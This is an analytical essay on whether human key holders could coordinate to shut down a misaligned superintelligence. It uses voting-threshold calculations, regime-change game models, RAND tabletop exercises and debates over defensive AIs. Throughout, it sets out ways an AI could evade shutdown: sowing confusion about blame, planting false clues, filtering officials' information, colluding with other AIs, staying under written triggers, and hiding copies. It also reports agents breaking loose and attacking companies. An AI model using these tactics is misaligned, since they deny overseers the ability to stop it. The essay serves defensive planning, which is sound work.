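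Lamport and colleagues require the loyal generals to agree on a plan and, separately, require that the plan be a good one. For the second requirement, they rely on something like a majority vote, which protects the group only against a small number of traitors. A few traitors can change the result only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and they argue that neither decision could then be called bad. This is less reassuring for a shutdown, because a superintelligence could persuade many key holders, and its persuasion could also be why the rest are evenly divided.

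"The Byzantine Generals Problem" describes a method that ensures only that all the computers in a system use the same input. If the input comes from a faulty device, every computer will use the same wrong value, so a missile defense system needs several radars as well as several computers. Similarly, if nine key holders all rely on one AI monitor, a single false report from it could mislead all nine.

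### Nine key holders

The effect of the threshold is easiest to see in an example. Suppose a dangerous system talks each of nine key holders out of pressing with probability 0.3, independently of the others. If five must press, the shutdown fails when the system persuades five or more of them. The probability of that is

126 × 0.3⁵ × 0.7⁴ + 84 × 0.3⁶ × 0.7³ + 36 × 0.3⁷ × 0.7² + 9 × 0.3⁸ × 0.7 + 0.3⁹ = 0.099,

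where 126 is the number of ways to choose five people out of nine, 84 the number of ways to choose six, and so on. If any one key holder can stop the system, the shutdown fails only when all nine give in, which has a probability of 0.3⁹, or about 2 in 100,000.

The one-person rule looks far better until one considers mistakes in the other direction. Suppose that when a safe system causes a false alarm, each key holder wrongly presses with probability 0.05. The one-person rule then causes a false shutdown 37% of the time (1 − 0.95⁹), and the five-person rule about 3 times in 100,000. The last column of the table adds a 10% chance that a single cause, such as a misleading report that everyone has read, persuades all nine at once:

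| Key holders who must press | Shutdown of a dangerous system fails | False shutdown of a safe system | Shutdown fails, with a possible shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 0.002% | 37% | 10.0% |
| 2 of 9 | 0.04% | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| 3 of 9 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 10.4% |
| 4 of 9 | 2.5% | 0.06% | 12.3% |
| 5 of 9 | 9.9% | 0.003% | 18.9% |

If people's errors have no shared cause, a threshold of three keeps both kinds of error below 1%. A much lower or higher threshold makes sense only if one kind of error is far worse than the other. Many people would say that leaving a dangerous superintelligence running is far worse, but a company whose products went down after every third false alarm would probably not keep the one-person rule for long.

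With a shared cause, neither changing the threshold nor adding key holders brings the failure rate below 10%. If 50 of 99 key holders must press, separate acts of persuasion would defeat the shutdown only about 2 times in 100,000, but the total failure rate would still be 10% because the shared cause reaches all 99.

The shared cause also raises each key holder's probability of giving in from 30% to 37%. That rise explains the whole increase in the five-person rule's failure rate. If the system persuaded each person independently with probability 37%, that rule would fail 20.7% of the time, slightly more often than with the shared cause. The one-person rule would fail only about 1 time in 8,000, compared with 1 in 10 with the shared cause. Low thresholds work because somebody is likely to resist persuasion, so a cause that can sway everyone at once weakens them the most.

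All these probabilities are invented, and 0.3 may be much too low for a superintelligence. If the system persuaded each person with probability 0.9, and no shared cause swayed several people at once, the group would still stop it 61% of the time under the one-person rule, but less than 0.1% of the time under the five-person rule.

### A group that would win if it acted

In the example, each key holder decides without thinking about the others. *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond, 2013) studies people whose decisions depend on what they expect others to do. Citizens can overthrow a regime if enough of them join an uprising, but they are unsure how strong the regime is. The regime can use propaganda to look stronger than it is.

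A simplified model shows how this can stop a group that would have succeeded. It follows *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (Lukyanov and Makhmudova, 2025), which assumes that people take their information at face value. In the model, many operators each control some of the servers that a system runs on. The system stops if at least half of them disconnect, but they do not know that half is enough. Each operator estimates the required share, with a typical error of 10 percentage points. Disconnecting lowers an operator's payoff by 0.4, and a successful shutdown adds 1 to the payoff of everyone who took part.

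In this model, operators do best to disconnect if their estimate is below 62.5%. Since the true figure is 50%, about 89% of them disconnect and the system stops. If the system makes itself look harder to stop and this raises everyone's estimate by 15 percentage points, only 40% disconnect. The shutdown then fails even though nobody has come to believe that the system is safe and every operator would have disconnected if they had known that enough others would.

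Distortion causes only part of the failure. Even with honest information, these operators would stop the system only if the required share was below 60%. If it was 70%, they would all gain by acting together, but too few would risk it.

Better information can make the distortion more effective. If the typical error were 2 points instead of 10, the same 15-point distortion would leave only 1% of operators willing to disconnect, because nearly all of them would see the same discouraging figure. Edmond finds a similar effect even though the citizens in that model are rational and know that the regime has a reason to mislead them. When the number of sources is fixed, sufficiently precise sources make the regime harder to overthrow. Citizens cannot tell a strong regime from a weaker one imitating it, and each also has to worry about what the others will conclude.

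Adding sources, by contrast, makes the regime easier to overthrow in Edmond's model, because manipulating each source takes effort, unless there are strong economies of scale in controlling information. That condition is probably the most important one for the off-switch problem. If the logs, test results and monitors are really separate, a system has to distort each one, but if it can distort them all with about the same effort as one, more sources may not help.

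Kyriazis and Lou (2025), in *(In)Effectiveness of Signal Jamming in Regime-Change Games*, show that propaganda always helps a regime survive if the first small distortion has almost no downside for the regime. If even a small distortion has a real downside, and joining the uprising has little, regimes still use propaganda, but the same ones fall as would without it. The risk of detection could be such a downside for an AI, so good auditing and shutdowns with little downside for those who join them would support each other.

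A few committed people can also make a large difference. Lukyanov and Makhmudova include partisans in their model, who attack regardless of what they hear. Suppose a fifth of the operators are certain to disconnect, and the rest know it. Even with the 15-point distortion, 71% of the others join in, up from 40%, so 77% of all operators disconnect and the system stops. The partisans disconnect their own servers and also make it safer for everyone else to act.

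These are models of uprisings, and real uprisings are harder to explain. Talgatova's review of the research, *Information Control in Autocracies* (2026), concludes that the long-term effects of information control are not yet definitively understood. The models show that distorted information could stop a group that would otherwise win, but they are of little use for estimating how often this happens.

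### How far a shutdown resembles a revolt

Unlike a revolt, which needs thousands of people to risk prison or death, a shutdown may need only one authorized person to press a button. Under a 1-of-n rule, any key holder who is sure that the system is dangerous can stop it, whatever they expect the others to do, so common knowledge, confirmations and majority votes become irrelevant. For a system that runs entirely behind such a switch, premise 4 is true only in the trivial sense that "enough people" means one. This seems to be the best objection to the premise, and it also explains why the original proposal let every key holder act alone.

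Under the one-person rule, though, each key holder may leave the job to somebody else, a problem game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose a shutdown is worth 1 to every key holder, but whoever presses loses 0.1, perhaps through trouble with an employer. If they all decide at the same moment and in the same way, each is willing to press only if there is at least a 10% chance that nobody else will. The chance that nobody presses is then 1% with two key holders and 7.5% with nine. The problem mostly disappears if key holders can see that the system is still running and have time to press later.

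False shutdowns make it hard to keep the threshold at one signature. If each one costs a company a day's revenue, its managers will want to require a second signature, and then each key holder again has to worry about whether the other will sign.

The premise is strongest when a system runs at many sites and survives if even one stays on. Suppose there are 20 sites, and the system persuades each person independently with probability 0.3, as before. If each site has nine key holders and any one of them can shut it down, the chance that at least one site stays on is about 0.04%. If shutting down a site takes five of the nine, the chance is about 88%. With a single key holder at each site, it is 99.9%. An escaped system would probably also have copies on rented or stolen machines, which may have no key holder.

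## False beliefs during a crisis

The models of uprisings assume that people know which regime they want to overthrow. If an AI caused a crisis, people might not know that it had. A shutdown needs enough people to agree that the system must stop (premise 4), so a system could survive by keeping people in disagreement about what was happening, even if hardly any of them thought it was safe.

### Not knowing whom to blame

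Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, described this danger in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his view that an AI working against a company or a government could recruit human allies or "play off humans with conflicting goals". If the government took dramatic action to shut it down, he said, the AI could create confusion about what was happening. A person on the street would not know whether the problem came from the AI itself or from a government or tech companies abusing AI.

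People who blame the AI for the crisis will probably support a shutdown. Those who blame the government may resist the shutdown because they see it as part of the government's abuse of AI, and those who blame a company may want somebody else to run its AI, leaving it on. People don't have to be gullible to react in these ways, because governments and companies could really abuse AI, and an order to cut off networks and electricity looks much the same to outsiders whether or not the emergency is real.

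The AI might not have to work very hard to mislead people. Christiano argued in a 2023 talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, that a world with many AI systems could become hard for people to understand anyway, because the systems would think quickly and know far more about their own fields than any human.

Confusion would matter most before an AI had gained much power. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems are in charge and anyone who wanted to stop them, even Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. Until then, a government that understood the situation might still win. But in *Paul Christiano*, an interview by Patel (2026), Christiano said that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough for people to notice when things start to go wrong and respond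 appropriately.

A series of technology failures that began in the week of the lectures showed how easily such doubts arise on their own. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed around the world on November 11, and that problems also surfaced at JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. Federal officials and experts said the failures appeared unrelated, but some lawmakers and media figures speculated anyway, according to *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (Waldvogel, 2026). Senator Rick Scott wrote that Americans "feel like they're not getting the whole story" and that he did too. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) reports that the outages set off panic buying.

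There was no evidence that an AI had attacked anything. But AI tools had found many security flaws, organizations were racing to patch them, and such patches can themselves cause failures. People could therefore have cited facts both for and against the claim that AI was behind the outages.

Here people were too ready to suspect AI. That may not help with a shutdown, because people can't tell from a vague suspicion which system to stop, and a few false alarms of this kind could make them slower to believe a true one.

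When AI agents really were to blame, the public found out late. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a post for the anniversary of the book of that name, recounts how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July, and the public learned only in August that the incidents had been much worse than the first announcements implied. A company that was slow to explain itself could cause that delay even if no AI tried to mislead the public.

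One reply to Christiano is that the person on the street does not hold a key. The public's confusion matters mainly for the more drastic responses, such as cutting off electricity, because these depend on courts, elected governments and many employees who hear the same rumors as everyone else.

### Officials in a simulated attack

Officials could be confused too. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND ran in 2025 on what senior American officials would recommend during an attack by an unknown enemy. Participants played the president's top national security advisers. Each exercise lasted two hours, required no preparation and had 11 to 14 players. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group consisted entirely of officials.

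In the first half, a huge cyberattack hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks came in from around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents had carried out the attack without human control. The agents had spread through systems worldwide and were taking over factories.

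What the players wanted to do in the first half depended on whom they blamed. The last column of the table adds what each response would probably mean if an AI was in fact responsible:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | Likely result if an AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to preempt China elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | The United States confronts a country whose help it needs |
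| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it | Useful partners search for the wrong enemy |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate with China quickly to lock down networks | The AI has less room to spread |

The players thought these responses were incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilize against China while seeking its close cooperation. An AI that wanted to avoid shutdown could therefore gain a lot from a false clue pointing to China.

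But the players also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. One was to isolate data centers that might be compromised, which is already a partial shutdown. So a group can sometimes agree to stop a system without agreeing on who is to blame. This is probably the best answer to Christiano's argument, because premise 4 requires only a shared belief about what to do, not a shared explanation.

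A coordinated shutdown requires knowing which data centers to isolate. Players in all four runs questioned whether the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of the affected machines, and they judged the government's current ability to be poor. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, and they would have needed help from the companies that made or ran them, some of which were foreign. Some players wanted off switches physically built into the machines in case an attacker had compromised the software. They also wanted a detailed plan for finding and shutting down infected systems, and thought the country had not done the thinking needed to produce one.

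After learning the cause in the second half, all four groups wanted to attack the AI but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In every run, at least some players wanted to continue developing AI for cyberdefense, which would be awkward to combine with a general shutdown. Two groups discussed whether citizens should help by destroying dangerous machines, but neither reached a consensus.

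All four groups wanted to cooperate with other countries, including China, and thought a back channel to China would be useful if someone set it up beforehand. Players in one run pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so the government would need a secure way to talk to its partners. Even with a perfectly secure line, China would still have to decide whether the American account of a rogue AI was true.

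### Exercises in Europe

RAND later worked with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, to run three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played members of a Cabinet (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks.

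The scenario involved no rogue AI, and the type of attacker was clear. The officials still spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding, because they had no clear thresholds for when a series of AI incidents becomes a national crisis. They wanted governments to agree on these thresholds beforehand. They also could not reliably evaluate the model themselves, so they depended on what its developer chose to tell them.

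The state had publicly backed and funded that developer, so acting against it meant admitting a failure. A misaligned superintelligence could benefit from the same reluctance without having to create it. If the system produced a reassuring report about itself, the developer would have commercial reasons to pass it on, and the government would have political reasons to accept it.

In the second half, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safety constraints and that anyone could download and run. The government then lost the leverage it had over a single company, much as it would if an AI had already copied itself elsewhere.

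### An exercise that ended in a shutdown

Players in these exercises do sometimes agree to stop the AI. One exercise in Washington, whose players included prominent AI thinkers and former officials, used the scenario from AI 2027, a forecast of how AI might develop over a few years. After the AI went conspicuously rogue, the players shut AI down internationally by unplugging all the servers.

The players lost anyway. According to one of them, it took a few months to lock everything down, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. Most of the group agreed afterwards that the AI would probably find a way to expand its power again, perhaps by social engineering or hacking. They had also unplugged every other AI that might have been able to compete with it.

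This is some evidence that people can agree on a shutdown, at least when the warning is as clear as it was here, though they agreed too late or took too long to carry it out. The defeat is weaker evidence, because it was the players' own judgement about what would happen next. Nobody played out what a superintelligence could do with a few hidden computers while the whole world was looking for it.

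### What these exercises can show

Smith and colleagues recommend games for problems whose structure nobody understands yet, since players can reveal which uncertainties their decisions depend on. Games are much less useful for estimating how likely a government is to fail. Four runs are too few for that, and RAND slightly changed the scenario between them. The scenario also deliberately left out who was responsible, so the players' worry about this is unsurprising. The games' contribution was to show that the players' responses were incompatible.

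None of the RAND exercises tested persuasion. The rogue AI in the American scenario never communicated with anybody, and the players could only guess at its motives. After a simulated week, they received a briefing with the correct explanation, which they had no reason to doubt. A real superintelligence might be able to influence the intelligence reports behind such a briefing, so the exercises probably understate how confused officials would be. However, real officials would have large staffs and more than two hours.

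In exercises based on AI 2027, the players decide how persuasive the AI is. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* is by someone who has run several of these exercises and thinks most players set the level too low. The level they choose is an assumption, so the result of an exercise is not evidence of how persuasive a real system would be.

### The trusted adviser

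The same essay explains how officials might come to hold false beliefs long before an emergency meeting. It considers an AI that does every remote job better than people and speeds up AI research a hundredfold. In its main example, the AI tries to convince a busy politician that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining them. Over a month, the politician hears much the same thing from the AI, a colleague, a think tank's report and constituents. An AI has written or influenced most of what the politician hears.

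According to the essay, an AI probably could not convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3, but it probably would not need to, because a slightly strange belief could be enough. For instance, it might delay a shutdown by persuading a minister to stop listening to the one official who kept asking awkward questions about the system.

**Officials will use AI for much of their work.** This premise is well supported. In January 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the AI model Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network, and promised leading models on every classified and unclassified network "very soon". Legislative staff already use AI to summarize bills and prepare for debates. One of the replies to the essay gives an example of what can go wrong. British police banned Israeli fans from a soccer match and cited, among their evidence, an earlier visit by the Israeli team that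 an AI had made up. Nobody had intended to deceive the police. The error became public, and the local police chief apologized and resigned.

**The AI will have earned their trust.** Suppose the politician once dismissed the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, and their state then spent $40 million on emergency repairs. They will probably listen next time, and they would usually be right to. If one in a thousand of the AI's claims is a lie and each claim takes an hour to check, a person who checks everything will spend about a thousand hours, or half a working year, for each lie they catch. Less suspicious rivals will get much more done.

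This premise is weak because a good record on bridges and budgets is little evidence of how reliable the AI is on questions where its interests differ from the politician's. Questions about whether the AI itself is safe are also fairly few, so people could save their checking for those. That would help against false claims about safety, but much less against a claim that an adviser is disloyal, which does not seem to involve the AI.

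**The AI will control much of what politicians read.** An assistant that chooses and summarizes documents can leave out a correction or describe it uncharitably. Somebody who knows the truth and visits a politician's office then has one argument against the many that the politician has already seen. The essay compares this to tobacco executives, who maintained for a long time that smoking was safe although others tried to correct them. The comparison is imperfect, since the executives profited from their claims and most of the public eventually accepted the truth. But that took decades, and people deciding on a shutdown may have only hours.

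**Other sources will seem to confirm what the AI says.** In the essay's example, six other sources support the claim about the adviser, but all of them trace back to the same AI, so each adds little to the others. The argument depends heavily on this premise, because a politician with one independent source could discover the other problems. It is also the most demanding premise, since it requires a single AI, or several that cooperate, to be behind most of what a person hears.

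A competing AI might expose the lie, but the essay leaves open whether that AI would be in a position to notice it or would want to expose it. Even if it spoke up, the politician might pick one of the two AIs and trust it too much, dismiss the contradiction as an ordinary mistake, or give up on finding out which is right. Any of these responses would be enough for a system that only needs people to do nothing.

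### Whether this differs from having human advisers

The strongest objection in the replies to *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* is that politicians already depend on advisers whose goals differ from theirs. Technical experts often exaggerate threats from their own field or have political biases. Politicians sometimes trust them too much and sometimes too little, which is a real problem but has not destroyed democracies. The commenter expects roughly the same from AI advisers unless decision makers become unable to understand the situation, even with help from advisers who argue against each other, and the simple default actions also become catastrophic.

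The author replies that human advisers have found it difficult to influence many decision makers at once. Politicians have also done nearly all the important thinking about whether an adviser was right and what the adviser stood to gain. A powerful AI would be an executive assistant as well as an adviser, so it would summarize the documents and conversations that a politician might use to check its advice. It would not need to tell one catastrophic lie either, because several decisions that are each harmless could be catastrophic together.

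The two then discovered they had been thinking of different systems. The commenter had weaker AIs in mind and agreed that people would be strongly tempted to defer to more capable ones on every question of strategy. The commenter still thought "persuasion" was the wrong word, because this deference would depend on the AI's competence as an adviser and hardly at all on its skill at persuading. That seems right, but deference could still prevent a shutdown if the AI advised people to leave it on.

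The first of the commenter's two conditions would very likely hold for a superintelligence, since few people could follow its reasoning, but the second may not hold. If people can switch the system off without a disaster, they have a simple default for when they don't understand what is going on, and it requires no advice from the system. They lose this option if hospitals, banks and power companies can no longer operate without it. The objection is therefore most convincing for a society that can still manage without the AI, and it weakens as people hand over more of their work.

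### Key holders who rely on the same model

A politician with several human advisers is partly protected from their mistakes because they make different ones. One may exaggerate the danger of a cyberattack while another exaggerates the harm from a shutdown, and the politician can see from their disagreement that the question is open. Nine key holders who each consult their own copy of one AI model lose most of this protection, because the copies have the same weights and tend to misread the same evidence in the same way.

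This can happen without any contact between the copies. The essay on trusted advisers suggests avoiding large shared memory banks across a government, to make it harder for one AI to coordinate what it tells different people. That could prevent some deliberate deception, but it would not prevent copies from making the same mistake separately. For example, if the model underestimates how dangerous a certain kind of behavior is, all nine key holders may underestimate it too.

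A key holder who refuses to use AI is not fully protected, because staff may use it to write the memos the key holder reads. Switching to another company's product may also help less than expected, because both companies may have trained their models on much of the same text. Even models with nothing else in common can reach the same wrong conclusion if they work from the same falsified logs.

In the first half of the American exercises, the players disagreed about who was behind the attack, which made it hard to choose a response but also reminded them that they didn't know. If each department had asked the same model beforehand, the officials might all have arrived convinced that it was China and quickly agreed on a response that helped the AI. People who agree too easily could therefore fail to stop the system, as could those in Christiano's account, who cannot agree on what is happening.

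A shared false belief is also easier to correct in one respect, because a single piece of evidence can refute it for everyone, while ten different false beliefs may need ten refutations. For example, an electricity meter might show that a data center everyone believed to be idle was still drawing full power. But somebody has to read the meter without going through the AI, and the others have to trust that reading more than the reports they have all seen.

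As the example with nine key holders showed, adding more people who use the same model would help little. For the same reason, giving each of them a personal AI to guard against manipulation would add protection only if those AIs had separate sources of information and did not share the main system's mistakes. People who ask a model where to find the original records can still read them and disagree, whereas they may not be able to check its answer if they ask whether the system is safe.

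## Protections and their limits

Giving every key holder a personal AI is one way to prepare for a shutdown. People could also agree on procedures while everyone is calm, or arrange for a system to stop unless they decide to keep it running. If such preparations worked well enough, people could count on a coordinated shutdown, and the argument's conclusion would be false.

### An AI on each decision-maker's side

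Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* that people could resist even a very persuasive superintelligence with the right help. He accepts the AI 2027 forecast of rapid progress for the sake of argument but objects to its worse ending, in which a misaligned superintelligence kills nearly everyone. In that ending, the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defenses barely improve. Buterin finds this hard to reconcile with the forecast's prediction of cures for cancer and aging by 2029.

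Most of Buterin's essay is about biological weapons and hacking, but better defenses against those would be useless if the AI convinced people that they didn't need them. He suggests two remedies. One is a "less monolithic" supply of information, which the fragmentation of social media may already be producing. The other is an AI that runs on a person's own device and is explicitly loyal to its user. A Taiwanese app that checks messages for scams and rumors on the user's phone is an early example. A person facing a super-persuader would then have "a slightly less Wildly Superintelligent analyzer" to help them.

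Getting everyone to use such tools would be very hard, so Buterin would start with politicians, civil servants and key people in some companies, many of whom already consult several AIs. For a shutdown, it might be enough to equip the key holders and the people who carry out their orders. Buterin calls all of this speculative and warns against treating it as nearly certain.

A defending AI might not have to be as capable as the persuader. It could quickly check most of the claims that came too fast for participants in the British experiments to look up. Even a mediocre defender could help a group much more than it helps any one member. In the earlier example with nine key holders, where five must press and a dangerous system persuades each of them not to with probability 0.3, the shutdown fails 9.9% of the time. If personal AIs cut that probability to 0.15, it fails only 0.6% of the time.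 But if all the personal AIs shared a blind spot, the dangerous system could exploit it to sway all nine key holders at once.

Buterin's other remedy, having people get their news from many places, could hinder a shutdown. It makes a single falsehood less likely to reach everyone, but it does the same to a true warning, and premise 4 requires enough people to believe the same thing. Key holders may be better off getting their evidence from separate sources and the alarm through one shared channel.

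### Who would build the defender

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agrees that relying on a single dominant AI is dangerous, but doubts that loyal defenders would exist in time. In the worse ending of AI 2027, a forecast which Kokotajlo co-wrote, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. The leading American company wrongly thinks it has succeeded. Its Chinese rival has raced just as hard and also has misaligned AIs, and American leaders wouldn't trust a Chinese defender anyway. Academics or small companies might find a solution in 2028, but the leading AI could by then be working to hold them back.

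Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in the same discussion that AIs would be developing the defensive technology. If the best AIs were misaligned and allied with each other, they could fail to develop technology that would stop them, or produce a poor version of it. Having hundreds of leading companies might not help, because they would all train their AIs with similar methods and data.

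Tom Davidson, another researcher, replied that an AI would risk detection by withholding good ideas. Its developers could ask it for the 50 most promising defenses and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts suggested an excellent defense that the AI had left out, the developers would have some evidence that it was holding back and could train it not to. Davidson admitted that a company probably wouldn't go to this much trouble.

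Kokotajlo replied that if outside experts listed the ten best ways to keep an AI company from amassing unaccountable power, it is quite plausible that OpenAI would be pursuing none of them. Most people don't take this as proof of bad intentions, because they disagree about which reforms matter. An AI could likewise work on many impressive defensive projects while neglecting the few that would stop it.

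Lukas Finnveden, also a researcher, thought this comparison was too pessimistic for a company whose whole staff wanted the defenses, because the staff would have far more power over their AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted the point but had imagined a company where the leaders trusted the AI and a few junior employees didn't. Their dispute is therefore partly about when work on the defenses begins. People who are still suspicious of the AI can build and test a defender, but after the AI has won their trust, they may see no need for one.

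The two sides also disagree about how far behind a defender could be and still win. Kokotajlo fears that trustworthy AIs six months behind would lose, and expects that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months. Davidson thinks a six-month delay would be fine because taking over the world requires physical infrastructure that takes years to build. That argument is reasonable for robots and factories, but persuasion doesn't require them, so a six-month lead could be enough for an AI that only aims to delay one shutdown.

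Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had not yet read Buterin's essay, put a more general question to people who expect defensive AI to stay ahead: where is the AI that can talk people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why did nobody build it beforehand? This is a fair warning that useful defenses don't appear automatically, but it is weaker evidence that they can't work for key holders. Someone in the middle of a delusion has to want the help, whereas an organization can require its key holders to use defensive AI before anything goes wrong.

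### Whether the AIs would stick together

Even misaligned AIs could protect people if they informed on each other. Finnveden expects them to cooperate instead, overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson sees no reason why they would all prefer to work with each other rather than with people. People can offer rewards backed by laws they are committed to upholding, while AIs plotting to break the law have little reason to trust each other's promises. For similar reasons, revolutionaries often turn on each other after they win. An AI that gains little from extra resources beyond a certain point might also settle for a modest reward.

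Finnveden favors offering such deals but doubts they would work reliably. Finnveden thinks there is a less than 50% chance that people would offer a large share of all future resources, even if doing so would secure safety. The AIs might also arrange for each to keep some power after a takeover, so they wouldn't have to rely on promises. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, argued that people couldn't enforce a deal with a superintelligence or check that it was genuine. Davidson conceded that superintelligent AIs would probably become good at making deals, while people might not.

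Some evidence suggests that AI agents can coordinate without permission. The AI evaluation organization METR (2026) found that about 700 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. But these agents all belonged to OpenAI, so the case is weak evidence about whether rival companies' AIs would cooperate.

An AI that informed on another AI would still need people to believe it. Finnveden thinks that once AIs are capable enough, people could no longer judge which ones were misaligned. Davidson suggests that some evidence would remain easy to understand, such as an AI's attempt to copy its own weights to another computer. Months of misleading advice would be much harder to prove. Key holders could agree beforehand to pause any system that another AI credibly accused, but then a misaligned AI could get a safe rival paused by making a false accusation.

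### Procedures agreed in advance

Some protections don't require a trustworthy AI. Key holders can agree to meet in person, to confirm important messages by a second route, and to stop the system under written conditions without debating the matter again. Each procedure helps with some of the four ways in which people can let a secure channel down:

| Failure | Meeting in person | Second route | Written trigger |
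|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reveals the contents | Helps during the meeting, not afterwards | No help | Little help, though there is less to discuss |
| Someone accepts an impostor | Strong protection among people who know each other | Strong protection if the routes are separate | No help if the impostor can fake the condition |
| Someone ignores a warning | Some help, because colleagues may object | Some help, if the second route repeats the warning | Strong protection if nobody can waive the rule |
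| A colleague sincerely passes on something false | Exposes stories that differ from person to person | Helps only if the route leads to the facts | Helps if the condition doesn't depend on opinions |

A second route could be a phone call to a number that the key holders exchanged months earlier. If an attacker has a 5% chance of controlling each route and the routes are independent, the chance of controlling both is 0.25%. If the messaging app and the phone line both depend on one handset, the chance of controlling both could stay close to 5%.

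The call would confirm that a colleague sent the message and believes it, but not that it is true. To establish that, someone has to check the facts independently, for example by reading an electricity meter on site. Requiring a call as well as a message also lets an AI delay an order by blocking either one. It may therefore be sensible to require confirmation for orders to keep a system running or restart it, but not for orders to stop it.

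A written trigger gives people an instruction to follow instead of a choice to make, and the robot experiments suggest that this matters. But someone has to write the trigger first, and *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no clear thresholds for when an AI escaping human control should set off an emergency response. Officials in RAND's European exercises faced the same lack of thresholds.

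Somebody also has to decide whether the condition is met. In August 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the highest danger level for hacking in the company's safety policy. After several days of test results and expert assessments, the company could not rule this out (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Its policy in such cases is to treat the model as having crossed the threshold. This is a good principle for a shutdown rule too, because an AI that created confusion about its own safety would make a shutdown more likely. But people would still have to judge whether they could rule the danger out, and a persuasive system might convince them that they could.

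The rule must also specify what to do once it is triggered. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version of that policy, pointed out that the company had not yet specified its responses to the highest danger levels. Without a specified response, people are left to argue about what to do when the system may be taking part in the argument. A system that knows the written conditions may also be able to stay just short of meeting them.

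### Making the system need permission

Most shutdown procedures leave a system running until people stop it. A procedure could instead stop the system at a fixed time unless people renew its permission to run. To keep running, the system would then need people to approve the renewal, and making them doubt whether to shut it down would no longer be enough.

The nine key holders illustrate the difference. Suppose a dangerous system persuades each of them with probability 0.3, and each is too confused to act with probability 0.4, perhaps because of contradictory reports. All these events are independent. Each key holder presses only if they are neither persuaded nor confused, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If five must press to stop the system, the chance that enough do is about 31%.

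Now suppose that five key holders must renew the system's permission to run, and that only those it has persuaded would do so. Each renews with probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, so the system gets five renewals only 1.2% of the time and otherwise stops. The people and the AI's persuasiveness are the same as before, but a confused key holder now counts towards stopping.

The price is that confusion can also stop a safe system. If all nine want to renew it but each is too confused to act with probability 0.4, it fails to get five renewals 27% of the time. Requiring fewer renewals reduces this problem but protects less:

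| Key holders who must renew | Dangerous system stops | Safe system stops by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 9 | 79% | 2.5% |
| 4 of 9 | 94% | 10% |
| 5 of 9 | 99% | 27% |
| 6 of 9 | 99.8% | 52% |

The 27% figure is probably too high for an ordinary day, because it is based on the assumption that people are as confused about a safe system as they would be during an attack. If each key holder were unavailable only 10% of the time, a safe system would miss its five renewals less than once in a thousand attempts. The 27% figure is more realistic during a crisis with another cause, like the week of outages in November 2026, when people might badly need the system.

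The 99% figure also depends on the optimistic assumption that nobody renews out of habit. Users of Anthropic's programming agent approve nearly all of its requests, and a monthly renewal could easily become a similar formality. If half of the key holders who are neither persuaded nor confused signed anyway, the dangerous system would stop only about 75% of the time. Automating the signature would be worse. Nitzberg's idea is for chips to stop unless they receive a message from the authorities every minute, but nobody can deliberate that often, so software would presumably send the message until a person intervened.

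Against a much stronger persuader, the new default still helps but doesn't guarantee a shutdown. If the system persuades each key holder with probability 0.9, it stops about 40% of the time when five must renew, compared with less than 0.01% when five must press. A rule that lets any single key holder stop the system does about as well as the renewal rule against both the weaker persuader (99%) and the stronger one (43%). The one-person rule stops a safe system by mistake when somebody believes a false alarm, whereas the renewal rule can do so at any renewal date.

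Few companies would accept a 27% risk of interrupting a product that customers pay for, particularly if their competitors didn't have to. A hospital or a power grid that depended on the system could not accept it. An army might worry that an enemy could disable its AI by keeping five people away from their keys. The rule seems easiest to accept for research systems inside a company, where an interruption wastes some computing time and the key holders can vote again the next day. If each vote failed independently, the risk of two failures in a row would be about 7%.

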